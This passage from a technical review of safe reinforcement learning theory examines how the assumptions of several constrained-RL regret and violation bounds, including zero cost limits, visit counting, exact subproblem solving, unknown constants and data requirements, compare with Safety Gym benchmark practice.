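Bai and colleagues allow scores between −1 and 1, so their assumption can hold for some constraints with a threshold of zero. It fails if the score is the negative of the number of unsafe steps, because the score can then never exceed zero.

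Under the first algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the agent may leave π₀ only when the raised estimate of π₀'s cost falls below the midpoint between its actual cost, c₀, and the limit, d. If the limit is zero and π₀ has a cost of exactly zero, like a robot that stands still, that midpoint is also zero. The raised estimate can't fall below zero as long as it is at least as high as the true cost, so the agent follows π₀ forever, with no violations and no progress on the task.

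A designer could choose a very small positive limit instead. If every unsafe step costs 1, a policy that meets a limit of 0.01 has an unsafe step in at most 1% of its episodes. But the gap d − c₀ is then at most 0.01, compared with 20 when d is 25 and c₀ is 5. The main term of Liu and colleagues' regret bound becomes at least 2,000 times as large, and the bound on the number of episodes run with π₀ becomes at least 200,000 times as large.

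Other kinds of theorem allow a limit of zero. SB-TRPO's convergence theorem is one, but it describes the result of training rather than what happens during it. Proofs for safety filters can rule out every unsafe step, but they require the model that these learners lack.

### From the theorem to the benchmark

The algorithms of Liu, Müller, Li and their respective colleagues all count visits to each state and action. A Safety Gym robot moves through a continuous space and almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its counts would stay at zero or one and the safety margins would never shrink. Dividing the space into intervals makes counting possible, but the earlier ten-variable example then has 10 billion states, which makes S³ in Liu and colleagues' bound 10³⁰. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that avoids the dependence on S by assuming a linear structure, but the violation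 bound in that work grows with √T.

The theorems also assume that their algorithms can solve difficult subproblems exactly. In each episode, Liu and colleagues' first algorithm solves a linear program with about S·A·H variables, and Li and colleagues' algorithm solves several convex optimisation problems. A neural network learner takes approximate gradient steps and may miss a safe policy even when one exists. Chen and colleagues' method is closer to ordinary practice because it works directly on the policy's parameters, but the policy in their language model experiment had only eight parameters.

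Several theorems use constants that a developer would not know. Bai and colleagues prove that a suitable constant for the margin exists but don't give its value. In their experiment they set it to 0.02, which makes κ less than 0.01. The learning rate in Müller and colleagues' theorem depends on the size of the strict safety gap and the total number of episodes.

The required amount of data can also exceed that of a benchmark experiment. Li and colleagues include a version of their algorithm for a learner that knows a safe policy but not its cost. It first runs that policy for up to

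1 + 8H²·ln(4nT/δ)/(d − c₀)²

episodes to estimate the cost, where n is the number of constraints. For one constraint with a limit of 25, a safe policy that costs 5, episodes of 1,000 steps, δ = 0.05 and a million episodes in total, this comes to about 364,000 episodes. Wagner and colleagues trained each seed in the SB-TRPO comparison for 20,000.
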